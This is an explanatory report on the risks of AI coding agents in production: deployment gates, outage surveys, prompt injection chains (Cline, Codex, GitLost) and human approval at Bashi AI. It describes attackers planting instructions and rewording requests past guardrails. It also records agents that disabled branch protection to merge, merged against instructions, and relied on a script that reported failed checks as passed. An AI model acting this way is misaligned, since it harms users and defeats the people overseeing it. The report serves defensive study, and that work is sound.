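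Some gates can test a new version under production conditions before customers depend on it. Cane (2026), in *How many times have you seen it?*, describes traffic mirroring, which sends copies of live requests to the new version and ignores its responses. This exposes the new code to real data and load, but engineers have to block the new version's card charges and emails, or customers will get them twice. Cane also recommends sending simulated customers to upgraded servers first. A failure there is a strong warning, but the test covers only what the simulated customers do.

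Birkner (2025) describes how a team at the monitoring company Dash0 added gates to its deployment process. Until October 2024, engineers deployed once or twice a week by pressing a button and following a checklist. The newer pipeline includes a waiting period and checks that every component is running the new version, that basic functions work and that no high-priority alerts are firing. The version check would catch a release that had updated only some components, which sandbox tests cannot do.

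### What people report about production failures

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey by Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies that develop mission-critical software. In the survey, conducted in July and August 2026, 81% said their organisation had experienced a production incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools in the previous six months. The article paraphrases this question, and "linked to" could cover anything from faulty generated code to bad advice from a chatbot.

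The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because large companies have many incidents and the survey counted a company as affected if even one involved AI. If a company had 20 incidents in six months and each had an 8% chance of being linked to an AI tool, the chance of at least one such incident would be 81%. The survey also did not compare these incidents with those linked to code that people wrote unaided.

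Two other answers are more useful to a team deciding whether to remove a human check. The leaders estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their engineers fully understood it, and 79% said their release cycles were no faster than before AI. Both figures are based on managers' impressions, and Undo benefits if readers conclude that debugging is the problem.

*State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), from Google's DORA research programme, linked greater use of AI to less stable delivery. DORA has a larger sample and no debugging tools to sell, although Google does sell AI coding tools. In the survey behind the report, conducted in June and July 2025, 95% of respondents relied on AI and more than 80% believed it had made them more productive, but 30% had little or no trust in the code it generated. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to more changes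 reaching teams that lack strong automated tests, mature version control and fast feedback. This is plausible, but it is an interpretation of people's answers about their own teams, and the tools have changed a great deal since.

In DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), podcast co-host Darin Pope's summary of DORA's May 2026 report on the financial return from AI is that AI without engineering excellence "just scales your problems". His co-host Viktor Farcic gives the example of an agent that is asked to add a feature and copies the way the team already works. If the codebase is full of flaky tests, which pass or fail unpredictably, the agent adds more of them. Each additional flaky test makes a passing result less informative.

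### What researchers and companies have counted

Counts of actual events are better evidence than opinions, but they often don't measure production failures. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for other companies, analysed more than 22 million workflow runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in its newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), reports that the success rate on main branches had recovered from a five-year low and that developers were repairing broken main branches sooner, but most teams still weren't shipping faster. The recovery suggests that the flood of broken builds in early 2026 was partly temporary. The success rate doesn't directly measure failures after deployment, because a migration that passes its workflow and then locks the orders table in production would still count as a success.

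The change failure rate comes closer because it measures the share of deployments that cause a failure. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* found that this rate had become more volatile. At many organisations it now swings by three percentage points either way, against an industry benchmark of 4%. DX, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, concludes that AI amplified the volatility but did not create it. Some of the swings are improvements, so more volatility does not necessarily mean more failures.

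Direct comparisons between agents and people give mixed results. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique and Miller (2026) had agents write their own versions of ten well-known Linux utilities, then used fuzz testing, which feeds a program random input to see whether it crashes or hangs. The agents' programs failed less often than the human-written ones and had fewer memory errors, but they were more likely to hang, for example in an endless loop.

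This is good evidence that agents' code is not always less reliable. But the utilities are small, familiar programs with a clear purpose, and there was no live database or other service that could fail. Shafique and Miller also stress that the results depended heavily on the prompts and careful human supervision. The hangs are a concern for a web service because a stuck process can hold a connection or a server that other customers need.

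In SWE-chat, a Stanford dataset of 6,000 real coding sessions that Bhati cites, agent-written code had more security vulnerabilities than human-written code. *More Code, Less Reuse*, a January 2026 study cited in GitHub's guide, found that agents' changes added more redundancy and technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder) than people's, but reviewers felt better about approving them.

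None of these three comparisons followed the code into production. A fair test would match agents' changes with people's changes of similar size and risk in the same system, then count how many of each caused a failure. Without that matching, agents could look safer because teams gave them the easy work. The revert rates that Meta and Vercel have reported could mislead for the same reason.

### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

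Four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week of March 2026 publicly showed how difficult it is to count AI-related failures. NDTV describes two of them, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents. On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout, in an incident that caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI assistant Q was one of the triggers. On 5 March, 6.3 million orders were lost in an outage after somebody deployed a production change without the formal documentation and approval process.

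The second outage lasted six hours and left shoppers unable to check out, see prices or reach their accounts. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’* that Amazon attributed the outage at the time to "a software code deployment".

The *Financial Times* then reported that a document prepared for an internal meeting had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. The newspaper, which saw both versions of the document, said the reference was deleted before the meeting. Roytburg (2026) adds in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, acknowledged in a note to staff that the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

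Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" because, it says, its systems let a user error spread further than it should have. But the AI tool's advice also contributed, since it led to the error.

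Amazon was counting incidents from about a week, while the deleted reference was about a pattern over several months. "AI-assisted" can also include an engineer acting on an AI tool's advice, which "AI-written code" doesn't cover. Amazon and the original document could each be right about the period they covered, but outsiders can't tell without a list of the incidents and their causes.

There was a similar dispute over Amazon's response. The *Financial Times* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. The internal documents describe a 90-day programme of "controlled friction" for about 335 critical systems, which required two reviewers for each change and enforced reliability rules automatically. According to NDTV, these rules applied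 whether or not AI had helped write the change, so they don't necessarily contradict Amazon's denial.

A rule covering only AI-assisted changes might not have applied to the 5 March change, which caused the larger outage. That outage lost about 50 times as many orders as the incident involving Q, and none of these accounts links it to an AI tool.

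## How attackers can use an agent's access to production

The failures described so far were unintended. An attacker can also cause damage through an agent that is working as designed, because the agent reads text from strangers and can do things they can't.

Suppose the online shop's coding agent reads bug reports from a public form. A stranger submits a report about the checkout page that includes instructions for the agent. If the agent follows them, it may change the shop's code or reveal a password to someone with no account at the company. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An attacker puts text where an agent will read it and words it so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

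### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the company let it write to any file there, including the billing records. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote it.

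Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and could not keep them separate. The compiler had authority to write to the billing file, which the customer did not have. Hardy's remedy was to have customers supply the right to write to a file along with its name, so they could pass on only rights they already had.

A coding agent is harder to fix, because it receives its owner's request and the stranger's bug report as one stream of text. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares this with an older attack in which people typed database commands into web forms. Engineers can prevent that attack by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model has no such separation because it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it.

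David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls these models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He advises designers to assume that an attacker may gain control of every tool the model can use. He also recommends that a model have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing.

### From planted text to a live system

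An attack on production through an agent usually has four steps:

1. **A stranger writes something the agent will read.** OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, from a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists issues, pull request comments, documentation, error logs, release notes and web pages among the possible places.
2. **The agent follows the planted instruction.** If this leads it to edit its own rules file, which holds standing instructions for the project, the effect can continue in later sessions.
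3. **Something valuable is within reach.** This may be a token in a file, a secret that the pipeline supplies to its jobs, or shared storage that a more privileged job reads later.
4. **The result leaves the sandbox.** The agent changes code or a workflow file, sends a secret out, or publishes a release.

Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, had a pipeline that was vulnerable to such an attack. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the company added a workflow on 21 December 2025 in which Claude read and sorted new GitHub issues. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. The workflow had no permission to push code, but it shared a cache (stored files that later jobs reuse to save time) with the nightly release workflow. An attacker who got Claude to run commands could plant files in the cache and use them to reach the publishing credentials.

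The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until he made the report public on 9 February. It then removed the workflow within 30 minutes. Cline also tried to revoke its token for npm, the registry where JavaScript developers get packages, but deleted the wrong one. The dashboard it checked showed no active tokens.

On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The release stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. "Compromised" is a strong word here, since OpenClaw is legitimate software and Cline found no malicious code, but the attacker could have used the token to publish something much worse. In its account, Cline explains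 how an attacker could have taken the token, but not who took it or when.

Cline removed the AI triage workflows and stopped using caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. It also replaced its permanent npm tokens with short-lived ones, and its staff must now test that revoked credentials no longer work.

### What researchers have demonstrated

OpenAI had a similar workflow, in which its coding agent, Codex, suggested labels for new GitHub issues. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (2026), Worty and Madder of the security company Depi describe how they got Codex to run commands and escaped its sandbox. They report finding a path from there to the pipeline that publishes the Codex package and gaining control over that pipeline. Developers download the package millions of times a month.

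Antipov (2026) points out in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* ("The Codex sandbox failed to hold the AI agent") that Depi extracted the tokens in its own test environment, using a looser sandbox setting than the one in OpenAI's public configuration. Nobody has shown that the whole attack would have worked against OpenAI, and there is no sign that anyone tampered with the official package. OpenAI still replaced the agent in the workflow with a call to a model that has no tools for running commands, which is all that labelling an issue requires.

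Other vendors' agents have had the same weakness. *Lessons from the Claude Code GitHub Action RCE* (2026), on Daniel Vaughan's blog, describes a flaw in Anthropic's software for running Claude Code in GitHub pipelines. The flaw could expose secrets and short-lived tokens. Days after it was disclosed in June 2026, researchers demonstrated the same kind of attack on pipeline agents from Google and GitHub.

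An agent can do harm without running commands or changing code. In *GitLost*, a July 2026 demonstration by the security company Noma, Levi tested a GitHub workflow whose agent could read issues, post comments and read the organisation's private repositories. After reading a planted issue in a public repository, the agent copied a private file into a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi got past them by rewording the request. Cline's plan to limit future automation to read-only operations would not prevent such a leak if the agent could still read secrets and post publicly.

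### Invented names and poisoned packages

Agents also install packages from public registries, which most software depends on. AI coding assistants sometimes suggest packages that don't exist. Attackers watch for these invented names and register malicious packages under them, so the next agent to try one installs the attacker's code. OWASP says assistants invent names frequently but gives no rate.

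It advises developers to confirm that a suggested package exists and to be wary if it is less than 30 days old, has few downloads, or has a single maintainer with no other packages. Confirming that the package exists does little against this attack, because the attacker has already published it. An internal list of approved packages protects better, though someone has to approve each new package.

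An attacker's code may run before anyone reviews the agent's pull request. A package can run a script during installation, as the unauthorised Cline release did, and the agent may install it while testing its change. The damage then depends on which credentials and network connections the sandbox has.

Well-known packages can become dangerous too. On 31 March 2026, attackers compromised Axios, a widely used JavaScript library, and one of OpenAI's automated workflows downloaded and ran the malicious version. That workflow had access to the certificate that identifies OpenAI's Mac applications as genuine. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attackers probably did not obtain the certificate, but the company replaced it anyway. OpenAI does not say that an agent was involved, but an agent that installs packages in a similar workflow would expose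 the same kind of secret.

The tools a team gives its agent need the same scrutiny. OWASP warns that a connected tool's description can contain planted instructions, and that the tool's supplier can change it after the team has approved it.

### When no person stands between the text and the customers

Suppose the shop's agent is repairing the checkout when a planted instruction leads it to weaken the rule on who may view an order. If the agent has permission to deploy, the change goes live as long as it passes the required checks. Those checks may test whether customers can still pay, but not whether one customer can read another's address. If the agent could only open a pull request, a reviewer might ask why a checkout repair changes an access rule.

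The reviewer might also miss it. OWASP says the most common review failure with coding agents is that reviewers concentrate on the requested change and overlook edits elsewhere. Still, the attacker has to get past a person who knows what the change was for, whereas an AI reviewer that reads the same planted text may follow the same instruction.

In July 2025, an automated pipeline released an attacker's malicious code to customers in Amazon Q Developer's extension for Visual Studio Code. The attacker used a stolen token rather than prompt injection. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that the token, which was in the build configuration, had inappropriate permissions that let the attacker add the code to the extension's repository. The code failed to run only because it contained a syntax error. AWS replaced the credentials, removed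 the code and issued a clean version.

In August 2025, a similar theft affected Nx, a build tool with about 6 million weekly installs. Attackers exploited a flaw in how an Nx workflow handled pull request titles and stole the team's npm token. They then published malicious packages that searched users' machines for sensitive data and tried to use AI tools installed there, such as Claude and Gemini. Strumpflohner writes in *S1ngularity* that the critical mistake was allowing anyone who got into the repository to publish. The team now requires a person to confirm every release with a second factor, such as a code from a phone.

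The attackers in the Cline and Nx cases published directly with stolen tokens, so reviewing code changes would not have stopped them. A team that grants an agent deployment permission therefore has to consider both that the agent may release a harmful change through the pipeline and that an attacker may steal the credential and bypass the pipeline. Keeping the credential out of the agent's reach, and letting the agent only ask the pipeline to deploy, reduces the risk of theft but not the risk that the agent releases a harmful change.

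### Separating strangers' text from credentials

The most dependable defence is to give an agent that reads strangers' text only the access a stranger should have. Under David C's rule, an agent that fixes bugs from public reports could open a pull request, as strangers already can on a public project, but could not merge or deploy the change.

A second agent, or an ordinary script, could hold the deployment credential and decide whether to deploy based on the test results and approvals recorded by the pipeline, without reading the bug report. It should not rely on the first agent's summary, because the summary can contain planted instructions. OWASP advises treating one agent's output as untrusted input to another. This protects the credential, but a malicious change that passes every check would still be deployed.

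The separation also has to cover storage. Cline ran issue triage and releases as separate workflows, but they were connected through a shared cache. According to Antipov, GitHub restricted cache writes in June 2026 for workflows that outsiders can trigger. This makes an attack through a shared cache harder, but whether it prevents one completely depends on each workflow's permissions.

### Short-lived credentials, fixed versions and signed records

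Cline's forgotten token still worked eight days after the company tried to revoke it. A short-lived credential that the pipeline issued for a single run would have expired by then, but an attacker inside the run can use it before it expires. Attackers did this to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, on 11 May 2026 and published 84 malicious package files. The systems that issue short-lived credentials can also have flaws. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes one in npm's system.

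Pinning every package and tool to an exact version keeps unexpected updates out of the pipeline. OpenAI traced the Axios incident to a workflow that used a movable version label and had no minimum age for new packages. A minimum age helps because people often find malicious releases quickly. The malicious Nx packages were available for four hours and the unauthorised Cline release for about eight, so a rule against installing anything less than a day old would have kept out both. The rule also delays urgent security fixes, so a team needs a way to make exceptions.

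These settings work only where somebody has applied them. After the Axios incident, OpenAI began introducing a minimum package age across the company. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the May attack reached two employees' devices that did not yet have the setting. The attackers took a limited number of credentials from code repositories, and OpenAI had to replace its signing certificates again.

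The agent's software must also verify that the plugin code it receives is the approved version. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw, disclosed in September 2026, in which Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI selected the approved version of a plugin but never made this check.

A signed build record identifies the repository and workflow that produced a package. The malicious Nx packages had no such record, so the team could tell they hadn't come from its pipeline, but npm still let people install them. The malicious TanStack packages had valid records because the attackers published them through the project's real release workflow. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten more malicious versions with valid records in August.

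A record can therefore be accurate even when the package is malicious. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for build security, argues that stricter isolation would have prevented the TanStack attack. Its Level 3 standard requires a build platform to stop one build from planting files in another's cache and to prevent builds from accessing signing keys. npm's built-in records meet only Level 2. Both runs that published the malicious packages failed, so an alert on any publication from a failed run could also have shortened the exposure by hours.

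### Models and filters that resist injection

Developers also train models to ignore planted instructions, but this only partly works. In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 8,648 attempts, about 3%, succeeded. The attackers' success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

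A 0.5% success rate is still high if an attacker can keep opening issues. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may resist every version of one attack and attackers learn from their failures.

A model that resists attacks in one setting may fail in another. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on web-browsing tasks, and none of 140 multi-step attacks succeeded. On a separate benchmark for coding agents, attacks planted in skills (packaged instructions that an agent loads) succeeded against the same models up to 100% of the time. Saban concludes that developers have hardened their models mainly for browsing. Another possible reason is that agents are supposed to follow skills but not instructions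 on web pages.

Newer models have come out since both studies, so a team should look for current results on coding tasks. Vendors' figures are hard to compare, though. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan used an automated attacker on situations taken from 85 recorded agent sessions. The report advises caution in comparing models, partly because that attacker had trained against Claude models.

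A team can add a filter that scans incoming text before the agent reads it. David C considers lists of forbidden phrases a weak defence, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and he warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. Clearly marking outside text as data makes attacks harder. A model that decides which changes can skip human review also reads text an attacker may have written, so Vercel has had to harden its risk classifier. David C also recommends logging the agent's failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early ones may appear in the log.

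## What an approval proves when agents can approve and merge

Many teams rely on a second person's approval to stop a harmful change, whether it comes from an attacker's planted instruction or an honest mistake. Auditors call this separation of duties, which means that nobody may both make a change and approve it. Companies also apply it to money, for example by having one employee request a payment and another authorise it. The second person may notice an error, and a dishonest employee needs an accomplice to get a harmful change or payment through.

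Branch protection implements the principle by counting accounts. When someone approves a pull request, GitHub records the account, the revision (the exact version of the code), the verdict and the time. The approval counts if it comes from an account other than the author's.

Requiring approval from a second account works as long as each account represents one person. Suppose one engineer at the online shop has an agent repair the checkout page, and a second engineer's agent approves the repair through that engineer's account. GitHub allows the merge because two accounts were involved, even if neither engineer has read the change.

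### Checking the gate at Bashi AI

Manji's October 2026 study of his company, Bashi AI, measures how often something like this happened there. The company handles confidential financial documents and was preparing for an audit, so it had to explain how each change reached the product. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once through his own GitHub account. One session managed the work and merged the changes, while another reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals. The two engineers had their own accounts and also used agents.

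Manji took the 786 pull requests that the team had merged and set aside 63 from a bot that updates software packages. He tested the other 723 for what he calls the "core gate property". A merge has this property if another account approved the exact revision that was merged and the required check passed on it, both before the merge. The algorithm works like this:

1. Find the approvals that accounts other than the author's submitted before the merge. Leave out any that GitHub has dismissed or that the same reviewer later replaced with a new review.
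2. Check whether one of these approvals names the pull request's final commit.
3. Find the runs of the required check on that commit that started before the merge. If there are none, the merge fails the test.
4. Take the run that started last. It must have succeeded, and it must have finished before the merge.
5. The merge has the property only if it meets the conditions on both the approval and the check.

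If a colleague approves the checkout repair at 10:00 and the agent adds a commit at 10:05, a merge at 10:10 fails the test because nobody approved the final version. The calculation uses GitHub's records of reviews and test runs and doesn't assume branch protection was on, so it can find merges made while protection was off.

| Period in 2026 | Merges | Final commit approved | Check passed on final commit | Both |
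|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 27 September, when administrators could skip approval | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October, when the rule applied but agents sometimes switched it off | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| From 3 October, merges into main | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |
| From 3 October, merges into other branches | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

For main, the record from 3 October looks perfect. All 263 merges had a second account's approval and a passing check.

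### The 71 merges that rested on an agent's approval

Manji then searched the saved transcripts of his agent sessions for the commands that submitted approvals and merges. From 28 September, his account approved 86 of his colleagues' pull requests, and an agent session submitted every approval. For 71 of the 263 merges into main (27%), an approval submitted this way was the only valid one. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried a marker showing that an agent had worked on it, so one agent had helped write the change and another had submitted the approval. GitHub's record looked the same as if one person had checked another's work.

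Manji decided some approvals himself and had a session submit them, and he left others to the sessions. He kept no record of which were which, and GitHub's record looks the same either way. Nobody can now establish who decided on those 71 approvals, and the study gives no way to estimate how many a person had considered.

The other 192 merges rested on the engineers' accounts, but they aren't a reliable sample of human review either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines. One engineer told him that review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, and the engineer then checks the findings and decides what to post.

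Manji studied one company with three people, and the period of full enforcement lasted two weeks. He also ran the agents, manages the two engineers who answered his questions, and had Claude's help with the analysis and writing. The 27% figure can't be generalized to other companies. But the study shows that a team can have a complete set of valid approvals and still not know whether a person looked at the changes.

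### How merges got past the gate

Agent sessions also used Manji's account to change branch protection. On 25 September, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it, merged nine pull requests with its helper agents, and then restored the rule. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later.

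From 30 September, during a security repair that the team had recorded as an emergency, scripts switched enforcement off before each merge and back on afterwards. In the five days to 2 October, 18 merges were made without a valid approval, and only 14 of them received one later. Anyone checking the settings between merges would have found protection switched on. GitHub shows only the current settings, and Bashi AI's plan did not give Manji access to the audit log through GitHub's API, so he pieced the history together from transcripts and a change log that agents had helped write.

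With enforcement off, the merge script was the only remaining check, and on 1 October it failed. Following the re-run of a failed job, it relied on an overall status that GitHub gives each pull request and did not look at the required check separately. The script recorded four merges as passing, although the required check had failed in three of them and had not started in the fourth. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main that day, so the new changes may not have been at fault. The script now reads the required check's own result on the final commit.

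An agent also merged changes where branch protection did not apply. On 14 October, agents had prepared a visual redesign as a stack of eight pull requests, each building on the one below. An engineer approved all eight within about ten minutes. An agent session then merged the top seven downwards with one command in 58 seconds.

Each merge added a commit to the pull request below it, so six of the seven approvals no longer matched what the agent merged. The tests on those six versions began 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all passed. The team's policy allowed these merges because it covered only main and production. The combined change, 1,325 lines across 56 files, then went through the full gate into main. GitHub had dismissed the earlier approval, so the engineer had to approve again.

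People could have made all these mistakes with a shared password and a careless script, but Manji argues that agents made the weaknesses more serious because they ran the same routines many times a day.

### Written instructions and enforced rules

In August, the research agent at Bashi AI merged two pull requests despite instructions to take no action. Manji's team often responded to mistakes by adding a standing correction to files that later sessions would read. Of 45 corrections written between 21 September and 8 October, 35 were text only, three had a technical mechanism to enforce them, and seven had a partial one. Manji sorted them into these groups with a model's help, and no second person checked the result.

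In *Only the Human Merges*, Grazier (2026) describes how he began enforcing his rule that agents never merge. He is the only person working on Whelk, a server with apps for phones and computers. Of its first 2,364 commits, 1,551 list an AI model as co-author. The rule was at first a sentence in a file, and on 24 September an agent broke it by merging a change. Four days later, Grazier set a permission on the server that blocks agents from merging. No agent had merged again as of 17 November, when he was writing.

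Another of Grazier's rules, against comments in the code, remained only a written instruction, and about 1,200 new comments appeared in seven weeks. He thinks agents follow written rules until they find a good reason to make an exception in a particular case.

Two rules in one project aren't a controlled comparison, and a single unwanted merge is little evidence of how often agents would have broken the first rule. The case for enforcement doesn't depend on that rate, because a server can refuse a merge whether or not the agent has read the rule, remembered it or found a reason to ignore it. This protection fails if the agent can obtain a credential with permission to merge. The server's rule can also be too general to enforce a particular instruction. At Bashi AI, the server blocked unapproved merges from 3 October, but an agent told not to merge could still merge an approved pull request.

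A server enforces only the rules that somebody has set. In a test on 18 October, Mikhalev (*AI Agent Governance*, 2026) used GitHub's documented recipe for merging package updates automatically. His test repository had one check, designed to always fail, but he had not marked it as required. GitHub's command-line tool merged the change within two seconds. Once he made the check required, the same command waited and nothing merged.

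GitHub's documentation advises people using the recipe to require checks. Required checks are harder to maintain for Mikhalev, who looks after more than a hundred repositories alone. If he renames a test in one of them and forgets to update the rule that requires it, every merge in that repository stops.

### Gates that cannot stop anything

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) argues that people often call an approval step a gate without checking whether a rejection would change what happens. If the reviewer cannot stop or alter the action, the click "records assent but does not control execution". Suppose the shop's manager has to approve the checkout repair, but a timer deploys it at six o'clock regardless. The manager's click then only creates a record that looks like oversight.

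Jarmak takes four conditions for an effective gate from a framework by Sterz and colleagues:

- **Power:** the reviewer can stop or change this particular action.
- **Evidence:** the reviewer can see what will change, and where, before deciding.
- **Freedom to judge:** no forced default or impossible queue pushes the reviewer towards approval.
- **Purpose:** the reviewer knows which risk to look for and is prepared to do it.

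Sterz and colleagues did not test the framework empirically, so Jarmak recommends that teams test each of their own gates. In an isolated copy of the system, a team can reject a change, let a request time out, remove a program that the gate depends on, and try other routes to deployment. The rejected change must not run, whichever route the team tries.

Two of Jarmak's own gates failed. Scripts could bypass her approval queue when some of its components were missing. Another gate, meant to make an agent reproduce a fault before changing the code, stopped enforcing this when a required program was missing.

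Bashi AI's gate had a different weakness. On 16 October, an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it counted both as ordinary approvals, and the changes merged without the fix. A reviewer who wants something fixed before the merge should request changes and approve only after seeing the fix.

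### Making approvals mean more

Manji proposes several remedies, most of which use settings that GitHub already offers.

| Remedy | What it adds | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | The record shows whether an agent or a person's account acted | On GitHub, an identity that can open a pull request can also submit a review |
| Required approval from a code owner, with only people on the list | An agent's own approval no longer satisfies the rule | An agent using a listed person's account can still satisfy it |
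| Approval tied to the exact revision | A later commit cancels the approval | It works only on branches where the team has turned it on |
| Approval of the latest push by someone other than the pusher | Nobody can add code and then approve it alone | Manji has not tested how GitHub treats routine branch updates |
| Agent credentials that cannot change the gate | An agent cannot switch off protection and merge | People with administrator rights still can |

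The first two remedies depend on each other. Separate identities make an agent's approval visible, but GitHub might still count it as a required approval. A code-owners file lists who is responsible for each part of the code, and branch protection can require one of them to approve. If the file lists only people, agents can still review and comment, but a person has to give the required approval. The file also needs a human owner, since otherwise a pull request could add an agent to the list.

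Tying approvals to revisions takes up some of reviewers' time. At Bashi AI, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals from 28 September because the code changed after approval. In 29 of those cases, the update only brought in the latest code from main. One engineer described approving an unchanged diff again as "close to zero effort". Spending little effort is reasonable when nothing relevant has changed, but frequent repeat approvals may get reviewers used to approving without looking.

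A team can also record who made each decision, but the record is useful as evidence only if agents cannot write to it. An agent's note that the lead approved a change proves only that the agent wrote the note. A person could instead approve from an account that no agent can use.

Manji turned these proposals into an eight-item checklist. During the study, his team had only one item in place, a merge script that reads the named check. Three days after the study ended, agents were still using his account. The remedies address faults he found, but his data can't show how well they work.

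### GitHub's rules for Copilot

GitHub applies a stricter form of separation of duties to its own coding agent. The person who asked Copilot for a change cannot supply the required approval, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. This rule in effect treats the agent and the person directing it as one party. GitHub can apply it because Copilot has its own identity. At Bashi AI, agents opened pull requests through people's accounts, so GitHub could not tell that an agent was the author.

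Whelk would not meet this standard. Grazier chooses the work, directs the agents and approves every merge, but no second person checks his judgement.

Copilot can also review code. It used to leave only comments, which did not count towards required approvals. Since September 2026, it has also assessed in each review whether the pull request is ready to approve, but that assessment alone doesn't count either. If an administrator turns on the approval setting, Copilot's approval does count, but GitHub dismisses it when someone pushes a new commit. A large company can turn the setting off across the whole company.

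In August, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot could automatically review pull requests from bots, including its own coding agent. GitHub's later announcement about approvals makes no exception for these pull requests. A repository that needs only one approval might therefore accept a change that one Copilot agent wrote and another approved. The two agents have different jobs, but they could misread a request in the same way. Before turning the setting on, a team can test this with a harmless change. It can also require a human code owner's approval for files where it wants a person to decide.

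### Amazon's sign-off rule and the cost of reviewers' time

After its March outages, Amazon was reported to have adopted a sign-off rule. As Rogelberg relays it, a senior engineer would approve AI-assisted changes by less senior colleagues. Amazon denies adopting the rule, but other companies may still consider one like it.

A senior engineer may know things that neither the agent nor a junior colleague does. At Amazon, someone who knew that the internal wiki was out of date might have caught the AI tool's bad advice.

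Careful review takes a lot of the reviewers' time. Suppose a department has 200 junior and mid-level engineers who each make three AI-assisted changes a day, and a careful review takes 15 minutes. That is 150 hours of review a day, or 3 hours and 45 minutes for each of 40 senior engineers. If agents double the number of changes, then unless the reviewers start to skim, reviews will take up their whole working day.

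PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* argues that the rule would add work for a much smaller staff, because Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025. That total doesn't show how many reviewers Amazon lost. Roytburg reports that the roughly 14,000 corporate workers laid off in the October round were mostly middle managers.

A rule for AI-assisted changes also requires a way to identify them. At Bashi AI, Manji linked 657 pull requests to agents, but only 229 of them carried an explicit marker. A sign-off rule triggered by markers would have missed almost two-thirds of them. Such a rule would also give engineers in a hurry a reason to leave the marker off. A rule based on the system being changed avoids this problem. Amazon used one when it temporarily required two reviewers for its most critical retail systems, according to NDTV.

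Companies also need to define who counts as a reviewer. After the Kiro outage, AWS announced mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack pointed out that AWS had not specified who a "peer" was, or whether the requirement covered access by an agent.

### How carefully people review

Manji asked his two engineers to rate, from one to five, how much they agreed that they had read and understood every changed line in agent-built pull requests. One answered three and the other four. The engineer who answered three usually reads "a good part of the diff, but not every line".

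Both reviewers said their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside it. One new test had passed in the pipeline, but when one of the reviewers ran it five times on a local machine, it failed three times. Only reading the change, or confirming what the automated tests had already shown, added little.

These are two people answering their manager, but other evidence suggests that review is often shallow or absent. Manji cites a 2026 study by Duma and colleagues, who found that most of the AI-generated pull requests they examined had received no human review.

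In five experiments that Jarmak describes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people checked AI output more when checking took less effort or when mistakes had worse consequences. An explanation from the AI made people less likely to accept its mistakes only if it changed the balance between that effort and those consequences. Approving a pull request takes a second, while checking it properly may take an hour, so a reviewer under pressure has a strong incentive to trust it.

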